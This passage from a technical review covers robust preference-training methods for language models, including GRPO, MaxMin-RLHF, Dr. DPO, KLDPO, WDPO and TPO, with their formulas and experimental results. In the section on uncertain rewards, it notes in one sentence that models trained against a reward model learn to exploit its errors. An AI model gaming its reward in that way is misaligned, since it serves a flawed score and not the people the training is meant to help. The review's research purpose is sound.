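Their test on real opinions used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. For each question, a country's most common answer counted as preferred and a random other answer as rejected. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B using a squared-error variant of the DPO loss. Over five runs, GRPO improved the loss and accuracy of the worst-off country and narrowed the gap between countries. During training, GRPO increased the weight of two countries, the ones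 the model had handled worst before preference training.

Ramesh and colleagues expect little benefit when the groups are balanced and equally difficult, and warn that the worst-group objective can lower average performance. They offer a parameter that balances worst-group against average performance, but leave open how to set it. Raw losses can also be misleading here, as they could be with Konti and colleagues' hospital patients. GRPO would give extra weight to a country whose people split 55 to 45 on every question, even if the model already predicted that split perfectly. The survey experiment avoided this problem because it always labeled the most common answer as the preferred one.

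Often nobody has recorded the annotators' groups. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, infer them from the choices:

1. Start with several reward models, one for each presumed group.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices.
3. Refit each reward model on its own annotators, and repeat until the assignments settle.
4. Train the language model by reinforcement learning, in each round on the reward of whichever group is currently worst off.

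They also prove a lower bound on the distance between a single reward model and the model that would suit a group best. The bound grows as the group gets smaller and its preferences more distinctive.

Their larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators who each had one of two opposing preferences. The inferred groups were all correct after four iterations. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers to 50 prompts with the original model's. The table gives the win rates in percent, averaged over three pairs of preferences.

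| Training | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 55.2 | 52.9 |
| One reward model, 2 to 1 | 56.3 | 48.2 |
| One reward model, 10 to 1 | 55.0 | 45.4 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6 | 57.2 |

MaxMin-RLHF apparently trained its reward models on equal numbers of each group, so the top row is the fairest comparison. The minority's lead in that row is about 4 points, which could be chance with only 50 prompts. The majority lost nothing, so these preferences may have conflicted less than the preferences for long and short answers in the example.

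Preference data determine only differences between rewards, so adding a constant to one group's reward model doesn't change its predictions. But it can change which group has the lowest reward, and therefore which group the training treats as worst off and favours.

### Mislabelled pairs

Both group methods trust the annotators' labels. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, designed Dr. DPO for data in which some pairs have the preferred and rejected answers the wrong way round. It minimizes

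$$-b\,\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\ell_i/b}\Big),$$

which gives each pair a weight proportional to $e^{-\ell_i/b}$. Suppose one pair has a loss of 0.1 and another has a loss of 1.0, which means that the model ranks its answers opposite to the label. With $b=0.1$, the weights are 2.0 and practically 0, so training ignores the suspicious pair. With their default of $b=1$, the weights are 1.42 and 0.58.

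These weights are the most favourable ones near the data, although Wu and colleagues describe them as a worst case. They maximize the model's log-likelihood, and a high log-likelihood is a low loss. Dr. DPO is therefore the optimistic counterpart of DRO, like the version that gave 1.4 instead of 2.6 for the ten losses. As with DORO's trimming, the risk is that it down-weights a minority's pairs, since those can have high losses too.

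They trained Pythia-2.8B on about 170,000 dialogues and swapped the answers in some of the pairs. With no swaps, DPO ranked 63.6% of test pairs correctly and Dr. DPO 66.2%. With 40% of pairs swapped, DPO ranked 55.2% correctly and Dr. DPO 58.8%. GPT-4 also compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. With 40% swapped, Dr. DPO won 61.7% of these comparisons and DPO 49.0%. However, Dr. DPO won only 56.7% when trained on the unswapped data. It is hard to see why corrupting 40% of the labels would improve the answers, so the win rates are probably quite noisy. On Llama2-13B, Dr. DPO won 63.7% and DPO 59.1%.

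### The whole preference distribution

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, minimize the worst-case DPO loss over a ball around the joint distribution of prompts, answers and choices, without needing groups or assumptions about wrong labels. A KL ball gives KLDPO, which weights each pair in proportion to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, where a smaller $\tau$ means more caution. At $\tau=1$, the pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0 get weights of 0.58 and 1.42, the reverse of Dr. DPO's. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on whether a high loss more often marks a neglected preference or a wrong label.

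WDPO uses a Wasserstein ball as its ambiguity set. Xu and colleagues approximate the worst-case loss for a small radius, so training minimizes the ordinary DPO loss plus the radius times the root-mean-square size of that loss's gradient with respect to the data.

Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$ for both methods, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data, instead of four times as much for DPO. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of analysing a worst case and leave open whether a better rate is possible.

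In their smallest experiment, they trained GPT-2 on simulated choices that mostly rewarded fearful text, then evaluated it as the reward shifted towards anger. DPO scored best near the training preferences, but its scores dropped sharply as the reward shifted, while those of the robust versions stayed level. With Llama-3.2-1B, they simulated choices using two criteria at a time from the ArmoRM reward model, then scored the trained models on five criteria, including some not used in training. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five.

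They also trained Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and ran six standard benchmarks. On the 8-billion model, KLDPO raised the instruction-following score from 62% to between 72% and 75%, and the mathematics score from 3% to between 22% and 24%, depending on $\tau$. It lowered the multistep reasoning score from 44% to about 35%. The settings were extreme. At $\tau=0.005$, the formula gives one pair about 22,000 times the weight of another whose loss is 0.05 lower, so training on a batch is close to training on its hardest pair alone.

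Xu and colleagues left WDPO out of the test on the 8-billion-parameter model because it required too much computation. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) lists extra computation and greater conservatism as the common limits of robust preference methods. Its method takes the KL or chi-square worst case over short spans of an answer instead of whole preference pairs.

### How large a radius training tolerates

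*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses a total variation ball to address shifts in the prompts. The radius $\rho$ is the largest share of a batch's weight that can move, in the worst case, from the pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest loss. With ten losses, nine of 1 and one of 11, a radius of 0.2 raises the weight of the largest loss from 0.1 to 0.3 and the worst-case loss from 2 to 4. At a radius of 1, all the weight goes to the pair with the highest loss.

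They trained Gemma-2B on 400,000 comparisons, both as a reward model and directly with robust DPO. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model picks the better answer, so guessing scores 50. The reward model's score is the average over four categories of RewardBench, with the standard error over five runs. They evaluated robust DPO on one test set from the same source as the training data and two from other sources.

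| Radius | Reward model, RewardBench | Robust DPO, training source | Robust DPO, MT-Bench | Robust DPO, HHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 60.9 | 61.1 | 69.2 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 61.3 | 61.9 | 68.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 61.7 | 62.5 | 69.0 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 62.2 | 64.4 | 68.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 64.5 | 62.5 | 64.5 |

The reward model's best gain, 0.6 points at a radius of 0.2, is no larger than the noise. At that radius, its score rose from 66.8% to 71.4% on reasoning but fell from 45.0% to 42.5% on difficult chat questions. Mandal and colleagues say they do not know why robust training should help with reasoning. Doubling the radius to 0.4 lowered the score by 12 points. At that setting, the pair with the highest loss gets more than 40% of the weight in every batch, and that pair may well be mislabelled.

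Robust DPO still performed well with much larger balls, though the experiments do not show why. Its accuracy also rose steadily on the training source, where nothing had shifted, so protection against shift cannot fully explain this. When Mandal and colleagues optimized for the worst case in the reinforcement learning step, trained on 5,000 comparisons, accuracy on MT-Bench rose from 59.9% to 61.6% at a radius of 0.1 and did not improve at any larger radius.

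### Uncertain rewards

A worst case can also apply to the reward of a single answer. Models trained against a reward model learn to exploit its errors, so developers sometimes train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the scores as a distribution $p$ and take the KL-penalized worst case, $-b\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/b}]$, which is the formula of multiplier preferences. Three rules already in use follow from it. The formula approaches the average score as $b$ grows and the lowest score as $b$ approaches zero, and for normally distributed scores it equals the average minus the variance divided by $2b$. Suppose eight reward models score an answer at 2 and two score it at 0, for an average of 1.6. At $b=1$ the worst case is 1.18 and the variance rule gives 1.28. At $b=0.1$ the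 worst case is 0.16, but the variance rule gives −1.6, lower than any of the ten scores. The paper still recommends the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because one low score can largely determine the exact formula's result. It reports no experiments with language models, and it stresses that the method depends on the spread of the scores being a good measure of how wrong the reward models are.

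### Three levels at once

TPO, which Jian and Yang introduced in October 2026, gives each kind of shift its own ambiguity set and radius. The groups' shares may move within a total variation ball around their training shares. The prompts may move within a Wasserstein ball, measured on the network's numerical representation of the text. The label of each pair may flip with probability at most $r$.

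The label part has an exact solution. A pair with margin $m$ has a loss of $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and if its label flips, the loss is

$$\log(1+e^{m})=\log(1+e^{-m})+m.$$

Flipping the label therefore adds $m$ to the loss. The worst case flips as often as it may when $m$ is positive and never when it is negative, so the robust loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-m})+r\,\max(m,0).$$

For positive $m$ the slope is $-1/(1+e^m)+r$, which is zero when $e^m=(1-r)/r$. The best margin is therefore

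$$m^*=\log\frac{1-r}{r}$$

for any $r$ below one half. At $r=0.05$ it is $\log 19$, about 2.9, where the model's implied probability of the recorded choice is exactly 95%. At $r=0.01$ it is 4.6, and from one half upwards it is zero. Ordinary DPO has no such stopping point, because its loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

This resembles the penalty on very confident predictions in Wasserstein logistic regression with uncertain labels. There, all the examples share one budget, but TPO gives each pair its own, so every positive margin is penalized. For positive margins, TPO's loss is the same as that of conservative DPO, an earlier variant that assumes a fixed share of wrong labels. In Wu and colleagues' test with 40% of pairs swapped, conservative DPO had an accuracy of 55.3%, about the same as DPO's 55.2%.

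TPO perturbs the prompts with a few gradient steps that raise the loss, as Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi did for images. This protects against rewordings only if sentences with similar representations mean similar things to people. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists systematically wrong labels and a mismatch between transport cost and human similarity among the limits of robust DPO.

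Jian and Yang built a benchmark from a collection of emotional texts. They introduced three shifts by changing the shares of six clusters in the data, replacing words in the prompts with synonyms, and altering the reward function that simulated the choices. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, in percent, with all three shifts applied together.

| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
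| DPO | 82.6 | 76.4 |
| Dr. DPO | 81.3 | 75.2 |
| WDPO | 84.2 | 78.8 |
| TPO, groups only | 82.1 | 76.1 |
| TPO, labels only | 83.2 | 76.1 |
| TPO, prompts only | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| TPO, all three | 85.3 | 79.9 |

The prompt part accounts for most of the gain. The group and label parts did not improve worst-group accuracy on their own, and adding them to the prompt part raised it by 0.3 points. Clusters found by an algorithm may not differ in their preferences, which would explain the weak result for group weighting.

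WDPO's advantage did not carry over to a slightly larger model. Jian and Yang ranked seven methods on average and worst-group accuracy, with and without the shifts. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, WDPO had an average rank of 3.2, compared with 5.3 for DPO. On Llama-3.2-1B, WDPO had an average rank of 5.8, compared with 4.2 for DPO.

### Tests by other teams

Almost all of this evidence comes from researchers testing their own methods, on models of at most 13 billion parameters. Ramesh and colleagues used real survey answers, and Mandal and colleagues tested on datasets separate from their training data. Most of the other shifts are simulated, often with a reward model or GPT-4 in place of the people whose preferences change. Comparisons between papers are therefore useful, and they are less favorable to the robust methods.

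Jian and Yang fine-tuned the same Llama models as Xu and colleagues, also on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, and ran the same benchmarks. The two groups used different data and training schedules. The table gives scores in percent, and for each robust method it shows the setting that gave the best instruction following.

| Test | Instructions, DPO | Instructions, robust | Mathematics, DPO | Mathematics, robust |
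|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 3 billion (KLDPO) | 55 | 74 | 8 | 19 |
| Jian and Yang, 3 billion (TPO) | 61.5 | 65.6 | 21.4 | 21.0 |
| Xu and colleagues, 8 billion (KLDPO) | 62 | 75 | 3 | 22 |
| Jian and Yang, 8 billion (TPO) | 75.4 | 79.6 | 19.5 | 20.7 |

On the 8-billion-parameter model, Jian and Yang's ordinary DPO did about as well as Xu and colleagues' KLDPO. Xu and colleagues' own DPO run scored 3% on mathematics, which suggests that it had damaged the model, so much of KLDPO's lead over that run may come from avoiding the damage. Against Jian and Yang's stronger DPO baseline, TPO gained about 4 points on following instructions and almost nothing on mathematics.

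Dr. DPO has had two outside tests. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports win rates of 75.2% for Dr. DPO and 74.8% for DPO on Mistral-7B, and 73.0% and 72.9% on Llama-3.1-8B, with errors of 1 to 2 points. The paper's own method, DoRA, is a compromise between trusting hard pairs and discarding them. It uses a classifier to estimate how closely each example's answers resemble ones that people prefer, then multiplies the example's loss by that estimate before taking the KL worst case. High-loss examples therefore get extra weight only if their answers resemble preferred ones. DoRA's win rate was 75.4% on both models, a clear gain over DPO only on Llama.

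In Jian and Yang's shift benchmark, Dr. DPO came last of the seven methods on the 1-billion-parameter model and had the worst average rank on the smaller one. The benchmark mostly tests shifts that Dr. DPO was not designed for. When Jian and Yang instead flipped the training labels of the pairs with the largest reward gaps, Dr. DPO did well while the flipped share was small, but TPO overtook it as the share grew. With random flips, rDPO did best. It corrects the loss for a known rate of random errors.
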